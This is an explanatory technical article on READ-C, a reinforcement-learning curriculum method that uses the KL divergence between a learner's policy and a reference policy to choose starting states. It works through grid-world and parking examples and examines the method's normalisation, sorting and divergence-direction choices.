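# Relative entropy between a learned policy and a reference policy as a measure of uncertainty in reinforcement learning

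## What do policy, reference policy and relative entropy mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes it. Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can compare the agent's action probabilities in a single situation with those of a reference policy, a second policy that people have reason to trust. It is zero if the two policies agree there and positive if they do not. Satici, Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications*, proposed using this number to measure the agent's uncertainty and so find the situations in which more practice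 would help.

### An agent in a small grid world

Suppose an agent moves on a grid of three rows and three columns. It starts in the top left square and has two moves, right and down. The bottom right square is the goal and the centre square is a pit, and entering either one ends the episode. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for falling into the pit. It loses 1 point for every other move, including a move into the outer wall, which leaves it where it was.

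Each square is a state, each move is an action, and the points are rewards. These and the rules for which state follows which make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field. The model also has a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the episode ends, with the second reward multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that follows the top edge and then the right-hand edge collects −1, −1, −1 and 10, for a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. The route down the left side and along the bottom has the same return.

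A Q-value is the expected return from taking an action in a given state and then following a given policy. In the top middle square, moving right and then taking the shortest route to the goal has a Q-value of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Moving down has a Q-value of −10, because the pit ends the episode at once. The Q-value also depends on the policy followed afterwards. If the agent tossed a coin at every later step, it would waste moves bumping into the wall, and the Q-value of moving right would fall to about 3.4.

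Satici and colleagues trained their agents on tasks including Key-Lock, which uses a similar but larger grid of twenty rows and twenty columns. The agent can move in all four directions. It gains 500 points for picking up a key and 1,000 for opening a lock, and loses 400 for entering a pit and 10 for any other move.

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return. One can work it out by hand for a nine-square grid, but it is unknown in most tasks of interest, so comparisons use a stand-in called the reference policy. This may come from a trained teacher, a search through possible moves or an earlier version of the same model. Satici's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Improving RL Efficiency via Online Autonomous Curricula based on Agent Uncertainty*, defines it as a proxy estimate of the optimal policy. Researchers who train language models use the term more loosely. As Mao,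 Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, in this setting a policy is a distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from which training began. This copy may not perform the task well.

Even an optimal reference policy can choose bad actions in some states. Satici points out that an optimal policy, as the dissertation defines it, guarantees the highest total reward but not the best action in every state. Suppose a policy for the small grid always moves right from the start. It never enters the square below the start, so its action there could lead into the pit without lowering its return. A state-by-state comparison would still use that action as the standard.

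### From surprisal to relative entropy

For example, in the top middle square, next to the pit, the reference policy might move right with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1, while the learner moves right with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. P is the reference policy's distribution, and L is the learner's.

The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, so rare events have high surprisal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Under P, moving right has a surprisal of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats and moving down has 2.303 nats. Under L, the surprisals are 0.511 and 0.916 nats.

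A distribution's entropy is the average surprisal of its own outcomes. For the reference policy, it is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. With two actions, entropy ranges from zero, for a policy that always chooses the same action, to ln 2 = 0.693 nats, for one that chooses each with equal probability. Policy entropy is calculated from a single policy and doesn't measure whether the likely action is good. Mao and colleagues give the same warning about language models, where low-entropy output is predictable but not necessarily correct.

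Cross-entropy mixes the two distributions: the actions come from one policy and the surprisals from the other. If the reference picks the moves and the learner's probabilities set the surprisals, the average is 0.9 × 0.511 + 0.1 × 0.916 = 0.551 nats. Some of that surprisal would be there even if the learner matched the reference perfectly, because the reference's own moves vary. Relative entropy is the part left over:

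D(P‖L) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/L(a)) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats

The sum runs over the actions a. Cross-entropy always equals entropy plus relative entropy, and here 0.551 = 0.325 + 0.226. The logarithm of P(a)/L(a) is the surprisal of a under L minus its surprisal under P. Relative entropy is the average of that difference over P, which equals cross-entropy minus entropy.

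This identity is useful in distillation, the training of a student model to imitate a teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives it for both orders of the two models. When the teacher comes first, its entropy depends only on fixed parameters, so training the student on the cross-entropy alone gives the same solution. Cross-entropy alone is not enough for comparing *states*, because the reference's entropy differs from one state to the next. At the start square, for example, both routes are equally good, so a sensible reference might choose each with equal probability. Suppose that the learner does too.

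| Square | Reference (right, down) | Learner (right, down) | Learner's entropy | Cross-entropy | D(P‖L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Top middle | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.551 | 0.226 |

Of the three measures, only relative entropy is higher in the square beside the pit, where the learner steps into the pit four times in ten, than in the start square, where the learner has nothing to correct. The learner's entropy and the cross-entropy are both higher in the start square.

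Relative entropy is never negative, although single terms in the sum can be, like the −0.139 above. The proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. Setting x = L(a)/P(a), multiplying by P(a) and summing over the actions with P(a) above zero gives −D(P‖L) on the left and the sum of L(a) over those actions, minus 1, on the right. The right side cannot exceed zero, so D(P‖L) cannot be negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

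Relative entropy is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which is the same in both directions. With the learner first, the same square gives D(L‖P) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311 nats instead of 0.226.

Relative entropy can also be infinite. If the reference always moves right, D(P‖L) is −ln 0.6 = 0.511, but D(L‖P) is infinite because the learner sometimes makes a move to which the reference gives probability zero. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of distillation, attaches the same condition to its formula, which puts the student first. D(P‖L) is infinite when the learner gives probability zero to an action that the reference sometimes takes. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, Satici and colleagues avoid exact zeros by turning Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability.

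### Where the proposal came from

Uncertainty in machine learning can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could remove. For example, an agent that has never moved down from the top middle square cannot know about the pit. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. If the floor were icy and one move in five slid in a random direction, even an agent with a perfect map could not tell where its next move would end.

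Satici and colleagues wanted to measure epistemic uncertainty. Their method, READ-C (short for Relative Entropy based Autonomous Design of Curricula), is a form of curriculum learning, in which an agent prepares for a hard task by practising on a sequence of related ones. READ-C creates the related tasks by changing the agent's starting state. It estimates the divergence at states the agent has already visited, restarts training from the state with the highest estimate, and later returns the agent to the original task. They reason that where the learner diverges widely from a good policy, its own policy is more likely to be suboptimal, so practising there should help. The READ-C-TD variant uses a trained teacher as its reference. The READ-C-SA variant has no teacher for the target task and estimates the divergence with a predictor trained on a simpler task.

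Earlier curriculum methods used other signals. One chose the practice task that changed the agent's policy most, and another moved the goal to places where several agents, training in parallel, disagreed. Satici believes READ-C is the first curriculum algorithm to quantify an agent's uncertainty relative to the optimal policy. The claim is narrow because earlier curricula had also used uncertainty, though without measuring it against a standard outside the learner.

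The stated inspiration comes partly from educational psychology, including studies of tutoring that responds to students' uncertainty and Lev Vygotsky's idea that students learn best, with guidance, in a zone just beyond what they can already do. It also comes from active learning, in which a learning program chooses which examples a human should label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the simplest strategy, uncertainty sampling, which chooses the example whose label the model predicts with the least confidence. In an illustration that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey, a classifier trained on 30 examples chosen this way reaches an accuracy of 0.810, compared with 0.730 for 30 examples chosen at random.

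Relative entropy was already used in that field. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, tested strategies for tasks such as picking out names in text. Some strategies used the entropy of a single model's predictions. Others used a committee of models, trained on different samples of the data, to find examples on which the members disagreed. One of these committee measures, which they adapted from earlier work on text classification, is the average relative entropy between each member's predictions and the consensus, which is the mean of all the members' predictions.

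The committee measure uses the same formula as READ-C but compares against the committee's consensus, which nobody assumes is right. If every member makes the same mistake, the divergence is zero. READ-C compares the learner's policy with a reference policy that has a good record, so it can expose a mistake that the learner makes with full confidence, provided the reference does not share it. This is an advantage over the committee, but somebody has to supply or estimate the reference policy.

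READ-C also shares a known weakness of active learning. Settles and Craven warn that the most uncertain example may be an outlier whose label helps little in learning about other examples. Satici and colleagues caution that the state with the highest divergence may likewise lie far from both start and goal, or in a region that an optimal policy rarely enters.

### Two directions and their names

Relative entropy is not symmetric, so every use of it must specify which policy comes first. Most authors call the two orders "forward" and "reverse", but they don't all assign the names the same way. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the usual convention: when a distribution p is held fixed while training adjusts q, forward KL is D(p‖q) and reverse KL is D(q‖p). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, follows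 this convention and uses "forward" for D(reference‖learner). *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also follows it and adds plainer labels, "teacher-to-student" for forward and "student-to-teacher" for reverse. But Mao and colleagues use "forward KL" for D(learner‖reference), which is reverse KL under the usual convention. A finding about "forward KL" in one paper may therefore be about "reverse KL" as another paper defines it.

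Names that state the order are safer. The *reference-to-learner divergence*, D(reference‖learner), is an average over the actions the reference would take. The *learner-to-reference divergence*, D(learner‖reference), is an average over the actions the learner would take. In the top middle square of the small grid, they are 0.226 and 0.311 nats, respectively. READ-C uses the reference-to-learner divergence. The committee measure in active learning uses the opposite order, with the individual model first and the consensus second.

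## How is the divergence computed at a single state?

In tasks with a fixed list of actions, READ-C uses Q-values to compute the divergence. The teacher and the learner are both deep Q-networks, neural networks that take a description of the state and output one estimated Q-value for each action. Relative entropy compares probability distributions, but Q-values can be negative, don't add up to one, and vary in size with the rewards in the task. Satici and colleagues therefore convert each list of Q-values into probabilities before comparing the two agents. The numerical examples that follow are new calculations from the published formulas, not results from the paper or the dissertation.

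### From Q-values to one number

The conversion starts by dividing every Q-value in the list by the list's L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled value and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/‖Q‖) / Σ exp(Q(b)/‖Q‖), where ‖Q‖ = √(Σ Q(b)²)

Both sums run over all actions b available in the state. Applying the same steps to the learner's Q-values gives L(a), and D(P‖L) is computed from the two sets of probabilities. READ-C repeats this for a sample of the visited states.

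Satici's reason for dividing by the norm is that discounting makes Q-values differ in scale between states near the goal and states far from it, so the comparison would otherwise favour states with large values. The division removes any common multiplier, so a teacher with Q-values of (10, 9, 9, 9) gets the same probabilities as one with (1000, 900, 900, 900).

Suppose the teacher's Q-values for four actions are (10, 9, 9, 9) and the learner's are (9, 10, 9, 9). Each list has a norm of √343, or 18.52.

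| Action | Teacher's Q | Divided by 18.52 | Teacher's probability | Learner's Q | Divided by 18.52 | Learner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.540 | 0.2603 | 9 | 0.486 | 0.2466 |
| B | 9 | 0.486 | 0.2466 | 10 | 0.540 | 0.2603 |
| C | 9 | 0.486 | 0.2466 | 9 | 0.486 | 0.2466 |
| D | 9 | 0.486 | 0.2466 | 9 | 0.486 | 0.2466 |

Actions C and D contribute nothing to the sum because the two agents give them equal probabilities. Action A contributes 0.0141 and action B contributes −0.0133, for a divergence of about 0.0007 nats. The divergence is close to zero even though the two agents prefer different actions.

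The two agents would also take different actions. Agents in these experiments follow an ε-greedy rule rather than sampling from the softmax. They pick an action at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest Q-value. With four actions and ε at 0.01, the lowest value in the experiments, an agent takes its highest-valued action 99.25% of the time. The relative entropy between the two agents' ε-greedy policies in this state would be 5.9 nats.

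With ε fixed, though, a divergence based on ε-greedy behaviour would be zero whenever the two agents preferred the same action and 5.9 nats whenever they did not, regardless of how much the choice mattered. The softmax allows a graded comparison, but whether the grades are sensible depends on how dividing by the norm changes the Q-values.

### How a large shared value drowns the differences

All four actions in the example are worth at least 9, and the teacher's favourite is worth only 1 more than the rest. A softmax alone would ignore the shared 9, because adding the same constant to every input leaves its output unchanged (*The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026). Dividing by the L2 norm first removes this property, because the constant increases the norm. In this example, the division shrinks the difference from 1 to 0.054 before the softmax.

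In the next table, the teacher's highest-valued action is always worth 1 more than the other three, and the learner always mistakenly swaps it with another action. Only the value of the other three actions changes between rows. The first row shows the result of subtracting each list's mean before dividing by the norm.

| Value of the other three actions | Favourite's lead after scaling | Favourite's probability | Divergence (nats) |
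|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (mean subtracted) | 1.155 | 51.4% | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 47.5% | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.054 | 26.0% | 0.0007 |
| 99 | 0.005 | 25.1% | 0.000006 |

Large shared values are common in practice. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that if one action in a state has a high Q-value, the others probably do too. It cites a measurement from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). After training on the Atari game Seaquest, an agent's average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04. If one action in a four-action state were worth 15 and the other three 14.96, READ-C's conversion would give the best action a probability of 25.03%.

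Nagarajan and colleagues also measure the *relative* action gap, which is the action gap divided by the absolute value of the average Q-value. When the gap is small and there are four actions, the preferred action's lead after READ-C's scaling is about half the relative action gap. So anything that changes the relative action gap also changes the divergence, including a change of network design that doesn't affect which action the agent prefers.

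For a more realistic example, suppose an agent in Key-Lock has the key and stands ten squares from the lock in a straight line, with nothing in the way. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Satici and colleagues used, moving towards the lock is worth about 827 points. Each of the other three moves is worth about 791, because the agent then has to make up for the detour. If the learner's estimates swap the value of the best move with that of another, the divergence is 0.00013 nats. Suppose instead that one of the neighbouring squares is a pit. The teacher's value for moving there is −400, while the learner's is still 791, though its value for the best move is correct. The divergence is then 0.046 nats, about 350 times as high, even though the teacher and the learner rank the same move highest.

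This ranking is defensible. Falling into the pit loses more than 1,200 points compared with the best move, while the detour loses 36, and an exploring agent will sometimes step into a pit it doesn't know about. The conversion gives more weight to larger losses, which is reasonable when choosing where to practise. But it measures each loss relative to the overall value of the state. The same 36-point loss in a state where the other moves are worth nothing would score 0.30 nats, more than six times the score for the unknown pit.

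The shared value can also produce a divergence where the agents agree. Nagarajan and colleagues note that networks almost always start with Q-values near zero and may need many updates to reach the true ones. Early in training, a learner might have Q-values of (1, 0, 0, 0) where the teacher has (10, 9, 9, 9). The learner ranks the same action first and has the same gaps between actions, but lacks the shared 9. Its divergence is 0.097 nats, about 130 times that of the learner in the first example, which ranked the wrong action first. A high divergence early in training may therefore partly reflect how far the learner's general estimate of a state's value has to rise.

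There is a simple approximation for states in which the scaled Q-values are close together. Let d(a) be the teacher's scaled Q-value for an action minus the learner's, and let d̄ be the average of d(a) over the n actions. Then

D(P‖L) ≈ (1/2n) Σ (d(a) − d̄)²

In such states READ-C's divergence is close to a squared error on scaled Q-values. This is a worry because of a result in *Policy Distillation* (2015). Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained student networks to imitate deep Q-networks on four Atari games, and compared several measures of the difference between student and teacher. On Breakout, students trained on the squared error between Q-values reached 34% of the teacher's score, and students trained on relative entropy reached 95%. Rusu and colleagues explain that choosing the best action can depend on very small differences in Q-values, to which squared error gives little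 weight. They were training students rather than ranking states, so the result does not transfer directly, but the table above shows the same weakness.

Subtracting the mean before dividing by the norm would solve the problem of the shared value, but it would also discard the size of the differences between actions. Whenever one action has a higher value than three equal ones, the result is the same whether the lead is 36 points or 0.001. A learner that swapped two actions of nearly equal value would therefore have a divergence of 0.41 nats, the same as one that made a serious mistake. Estimated Q-values always contain some error, so many of the highest divergences might come from states where the choice of action hardly matters.

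### The ceiling on confidence

The favourite's probability in the first row of the table, 51.4%, is the highest that this conversion can give to any action when there are four. After the division, the list of Q-values is a vector of length 1. The favourite's lead over the average of the other three is the dot product of that vector with (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓), and it cannot exceed the length of this second vector, which is √(4/3) = 1.155. For a given average lead, the softmax gives the favourite most when the other three are equal. The highest possible probability is therefore

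e^1.155 / (e^1.155 + 3) = 0.514

When the Q-values of n actions are scaled to unit length, the best action can lead the others by at most √(n/(n − 1)). This limits its softmax probability to about 80% with two actions and 24% with ten. Reaching the limit requires the other actions to have equal Q-values and all the Q-values to sum to zero, as in the proportions (3, −1, −1, −1) for four actions. With four actions, the limit falls to 47.5% if no Q-value is negative and to 37% if none is positive.

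Even a fully trained agent that always takes the same action in a state will look uncertain, because the conversion gives that action a probability of at most 0.514. At that maximum, the policy entropy is still 1.23 nats, compared with 1.39 for an agent that chooses among the four actions at random. The conversion also gives every action a probability of at least 0.095, even one that leads straight into a pit. An advantage of these limits is that no ratio of probabilities can exceed 0.514/0.095, so the divergence is never more than 1.69 nats.

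The same operation appears in work on image classifiers. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, found that a classifier's raw outputs keep growing during training, which makes its predictions too confident even for images unlike any it has seen. They divided the outputs by their L2 norm during training, but showed that this keeps the training loss above a certain level, which can make the network hard to train. Their bound is looser than the exact ceiling on confidence and would allow 71% for four classes, but they reached the same conclusion. As a remedy, they also divided the normalised outputs by a small number, the temperature, which they set to 0.04 for one of their main datasets.

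READ-C has no such temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. A temperature of 0.04 would raise the divergence between (10, 9, 9, 9) and (9, 10, 9, 9) from 0.0007 to 0.56 nats. The divergence would still depend on the shared value, and the same mistake with a shared value of 99 instead of 9 would score only 0.004 nats. The classifiers also have an advantage because they train with the normalisation in place and can adapt their outputs to it. A Q-network's outputs have to predict returns, so they still include whatever the returns have in common.

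Rusu and colleagues divided the teacher's Q-values by a temperature of 0.01, without any norm, and applied the softmax. Adding the same amount to every Q-value still leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the four-action state with Seaquest's figures, this method would give the best action a probability of 95% instead of 25.03%. According to *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), a softmax of raw Q-values may be nearly uniform, so a little noise in the student can change the order of the actions. The low temperature reduces this danger. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) still uses the method, for agents that manage mobile phone networks.

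The effect of a fixed temperature depends on the units of reward, which is the drawback that led Satici to use the norm. In Key-Lock, dividing the 36-point detour by 0.01 gives a lead of 3,600, so the divergence for swapping the two moves would be about 3,600 nats. An alternative is to set a single temperature for each task, based on the typical gap between actions across its states. Values shared by all actions would then cancel out and larger gaps would still count for more, but this would add one more number to choose. The same temperature would have to apply to both agents. Rusu and colleagues could leave the student's outputs unscaled because they trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, whereas READ-C's learner outputs its own Q-values.

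### The sorting step in the dissertation

The dissertation adds a step that is missing from the paper. Before normalising, it sorts each agent's Q-values by size. Satici's reason is that a state may have several optimal actions. If the learner knows one of them and not the other, the divergence will be high even though the learner can already act optimally there, and more practice in that state would be of little use. Sorting is supposed to lower the divergence in such states. (Whether equally good actions also distort judgements of an agent's skill is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

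Sorting does not help in the case Satici describes. Suppose two actions are equally good but the learner has discovered only one of them, so the teacher's Q-values are (10, 10, 5, 5) and the learner's are (10, 5, 5, 5). Without sorting, the divergence is 0.012 nats. Sorting from lowest to highest gives (5, 5, 10, 10) and (5, 5, 5, 10). The learner's 10 is still paired with a 10, and one of its 5s is still paired with the teacher's other 10, so the divergence is still 0.012 nats.

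Sorting does help when the teacher and the learner have each discovered a different one of the two good actions. The teacher's list might be (10, 5, 5, 5) and the learner's (5, 10, 5, 5). Both become (5, 5, 5, 10) after sorting, so the divergence is zero. But the lists would look the same if the teacher were right and the learner wrong. Sorting discards which action each value belongs to, so the divergence is zero whether the disagreement is harmless or serious.

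For the same reason, sorting reduces the divergence between (10, 9, 9, 9) and (9, 10, 9, 9) from 0.0007 to exactly zero. The effect is larger in the small grid from the introduction, where moving right from the square beside the pit has a Q-value of 6.2 and moving down has a Q-value of −10. A learner that swapped these values would head for the pit whenever it was not exploring, yet sorting would reduce its divergence from 0.82 nats to zero.

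More generally, sorting can never raise the divergence. Of all the ways to pair one agent's probabilities with the other's, pairing them in order of size gives the lowest relative entropy, by the rearrangement inequality, a standard result about sums of products. The sorted divergence therefore compares the shapes of the two lists, such as how far the most probable action stands out and how many are close behind. This may give some indication of whether the learner's preferences are as definite as the teacher's, but it cannot show whether they are the right preferences. Satici and colleagues intend the measure to show the latter, since they describe it as reflecting how inaccurate the agent is in choosing actions.

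In both the teacher and predictor variants, the paper's pseudocode normalises the Q-values and applies softmax without sorting, while the dissertation's pseudocode includes a sorting step. Anyone reproducing READ-C has to choose between them, and only the unsorted version matches the stated aim.

### Continuous actions

Some tasks have no list of actions to sum over. In the parking task that Satici and colleagues used, the agent steers a car by choosing a velocity and an angular velocity, each anywhere between −1 and 1. Its policy is a normal (Gaussian) distribution. A network called the actor outputs a mean μ, which is the centre of the range of actions the agent is likely to take, and a standard deviation σ, which is how widely its actions vary around that centre. The relative entropy between two normal distributions has an exact formula. With P for the reference policy and L for the learner,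 it is

D(P‖L) = ln(σ_L/σ_P) + σ_P²/(2σ_L²) + (μ_P − μ_L)²/(2σ_L²) − ½

The first term grows as the learner's actions become more spread out than the reference's, and the second grows as they become less spread out. These two terms and the −½ sum to zero when the spreads are equal and to a positive number otherwise. The third term is the squared distance between the two means, relative to the learner's spread. If the action has two or more dimensions that vary independently, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each dimension.

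Suppose that the teacher's mean velocity in some state is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Learner's mean and standard deviation | First term | Second term | Third term | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 (right on average, but erratic) | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 (too slow and erratic) | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 (too slow and consistent) | 0 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

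The second and third learners have the same average error, but the consistent one's divergence is about four times as high because it almost never selects the velocities that the teacher selects most often. The calculation doesn't use Q-values or an L2 norm, so shared values cannot mask the differences, and the divergence has no upper limit like the one for discrete actions. A divergence of 0.5 nats in the parking task is therefore hardly comparable to one of 0.5 nats in Key-Lock.

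The divergence also depends on the teacher's spread. If the teacher's standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the divergence in the first row would be 2.90 nats instead of 0.65, with no change in the learner's behaviour. A state can therefore rank highly because the teacher is very consistent there, even if the learner's average action is already correct.

Satici and colleagues omit the −½ from the formula in their paper, so two identical policies would score 0.5 instead of zero. The dissertation includes the term in its definition of the measure but omits it in the convergence proof. The omission does not affect the choice of starting state, because adding the same constant to every state's score does not change their order. It would, however, mislead someone who took the score itself as a measure of disagreement.

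### Combining similar states

The divergence at a single state can vary a lot from one training run to the next, especially in remote states that the agent seldom visits. READ-C can therefore group the sampled states into clusters. It uses agglomerative clustering, which starts with each state in its own cluster and merges clusters step by step. Each step makes the merger that adds least to the variation within clusters (Ward's criterion), and the process stops when the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen cutoff. Satici preferred this to two other common clustering methods after looking at the clusters each produced in Key-Lock.

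READ-C calculates the divergence at each state in the same way, then combines the values within each cluster. It starts the next round of training from a random state in the cluster with the highest result. Both the paper and the dissertation say only that the values are "aggregated". An average seems the natural reading, since a sum would favour clusters with more states.

Averaging over a cluster makes the estimate steadier, but it can hide a single state with high divergence. If one state in a cluster of ten has a divergence of 0.30 nats and the other nine have none, the cluster's average is 0.03, and a cluster in which every state scores 0.04 would rank above it. Even if READ-C selected the cluster with the high-divergence state, the random choice of a starting state would miss that state nine times out of ten, though the agent might still reach it from nearby.

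How much clustering helps seems to depend on the size of the task. Satici and colleagues varied the number of clusters in the variant of READ-C that uses a predictor. The number of clusters made little difference on a 10 × 10 Key-Lock grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, 100 or 200 clusters worked best. On a 30 × 30 grid, using single states worked best, with 1,000 clusters close behind. In a second grid task, where the agent collects flags in a particular order, the number of clusters had little influence at any grid size.

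## Why does the direction of the divergence matter?

READ-C calculates D(reference‖learner). The opposite order, D(learner‖reference), can rank the same learners differently. READ-C restarts training wherever the score is highest, so the direction can change where the agent practises.

### What each direction averages over

The reference-to-learner divergence averages over the reference's actions, so it is high when the learner rarely takes an action that the reference takes often. The learner-to-reference divergence averages over the learner's actions, so it is high when the learner often takes an action that the reference rarely takes.

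The difference is greatest when the reference always takes the same action, a*. Then P(a*) = 1, the terms for all other actions are zero, and

D(P‖L) = 1 × ln(1/L(a*)) = −ln L(a*)

This is the surprisal of the reference's action under the learner's policy. A learner that takes a* half the time scores 0.69 nats, and one that takes it 1% of the time scores 4.61. The score doesn't depend on what the learner does instead, so bumping into a wall counts the same as walking into a pit.

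The learner-to-reference divergence is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the reference never takes, as in the small grid. A learner that does this once in a million moves gets the same infinite score as one that always does, so this direction cannot rank the two. This is a practical point in favour of the direction Satici and colleagues chose, though they don't give it as a reason.

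The reference-to-learner divergence has a similar problem when there are several best actions. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) considers a reference that chooses equally among them. Apart from a constant, the divergence is then the average of −ln L(a) over the best actions. It would be infinite for a learner that always takes the same one of two best actions, even though that learner plays perfectly.

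### Two learners whose ranking flips

Suppose a state has two good actions and one bad one.

| | Good action 1 | Good action 2 | Bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (P) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Learner A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Learner B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Learner A knows one of the two good actions. Learner B knows nothing and takes the bad action a third of the time. With the reference first, the divergences are

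D(P‖A) = 0.49 ln(0.49/0.96) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.02) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.02) = −0.33 + 1.57 + 0 = 1.24 nats

D(P‖B) = 2 × 0.49 ln(0.49/0.333) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.333) = 0.38 − 0.06 = 0.32 nats

With the learner first, they are

D(A‖P) = 0.96 ln(0.96/0.49) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.49) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.02) = 0.646 − 0.064 + 0 = 0.58 nats

D(B‖P) = 2 × 0.333 ln(0.333/0.49) + 0.333 ln(0.333/0.02) = −0.257 + 0.938 = 0.68 nats

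READ-C's direction rates A almost four times as bad as B, while the other direction rates B slightly worse. A's high score comes entirely from the second good action, which the reference takes 49% of the time and A takes 2% of the time. When the learner comes first, the divergence weights that action by the learner's probability of taking it, which is only 0.02.

If the two good actions are equally good, A earns as much reward as the reference, because both take the bad action 2% of the time. Only B needs practice. The dissertation's sorting step would not change A's score of 1.24, just as it did not help in the earlier example with two equally good actions.

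The reference-to-learner divergence of 1.24 does reflect a gap in A's knowledge, because A would be badly prepared if an obstacle later blocked the first good action. But it is a poor guide to how much reward A is losing now.

### When the direction matters in READ-C

For tasks with a fixed list of actions, READ-C's conversion of Q-values to probabilities mostly removes the difference between the two directions. It keeps the probabilities close together, and the divergence is then approximately a squared difference, which is the same in both directions. In the Key-Lock example with an unknown pit beside the agent, the reference-to-learner divergence is 0.046 nats and the learner-to-reference divergence is 0.055. When the teacher's Q-values are (10, 10, 5, 5) and the learner's are (10, 5, 5, 5), the two figures are 0.012 and 0.011.

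In the parking task, READ-C instead compares normal distributions directly. The example teacher again has a mean velocity of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Learner's mean and standard deviation | D(reference‖learner) | D(learner‖reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 (right on average, but erratic) | 0.65 | 2.90 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 (too slow and erratic) | 1.15 | 7.40 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 (too slow and consistent) | 4.50 | 4.50 |

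READ-C uses the reference-to-learner divergence, which gives the highest score to the learner that is too slow but consistent. The learner-to-reference divergence gives the highest score to the learner that is too slow and erratic, whose velocities are on average furthest from the teacher's. An erratic learner sometimes picks the right velocity by chance, which lowers the reference-to-learner divergence. It also tries velocities that the teacher almost never uses, which raises the learner-to-reference divergence.

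The dissertation's notation is inconsistent about the order of the two policies. Its definition of the measure puts the true policy first, but its convergence section writes D(R‖Q), where R is the agent's policy and Q is the optimal one. The formula for normal distributions that follows is still the one for D(Q‖R), so the slip seems to be in the notation, with the intended direction unchanged. Implementing D(R‖Q) as written would give 2.90 instead of 0.65 for the first learner in the table.

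### Which direction measures lost reward

The learner-to-reference divergence has an exact meaning in terms of reward only when the agent's objective includes an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its choices varied. Many reinforcement-learning methods add this bonus to encourage exploration. A temperature, τ, sets its size.

In a single state where action a earns r(a), a learner with policy L then has the value

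J(L) = Σ L(a) [r(a) − τ ln L(a)]

The policy with the highest value, known as the soft-optimal policy, is a softmax of the rewards divided by τ:

P(a) = exp(r(a)/τ)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(b)/τ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = τ ln P(a) + τ ln Z. Putting this into the formula for J(L) gives

J(L) = τ ln Z − τ Σ L(a) ln(L(a)/P(a)) = τ ln Z − τ D(L‖P)

The divergence is zero when the learner's policy equals the soft-optimal policy, so the best possible value is τ ln Z. Any other policy falls short of this value by exactly τ·D(learner‖soft-optimal policy).

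We can check this with the two learners. With τ = 1, the reference (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) is soft-optimal if each good action earns 3.2 points more than the bad one. A earns the same reward as the reference, but its entropy is 0.20 nats instead of 0.78, so its entropy bonus is 0.58 points lower. B earns 1.00 point less in reward but 0.32 more in entropy bonus, a net loss of 0.68. These losses match the learner-to-reference divergences above.

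A's loss of 0.58 consists entirely of missing bonus, so this direction also overstates A's practical shortcomings. Lowering the temperature reduces this overstatement. If the rewards stay the same and τ falls to 0.5, the losses are 0.31 for A and 0.86 for B. As τ approaches zero, they approach 0.06 and 1.07, which are the losses in ordinary reward compared with always taking a good action. The reference-to-learner divergence still makes A look worse at τ = 0.5, because it is 1.28 for A and 0.40 for B.

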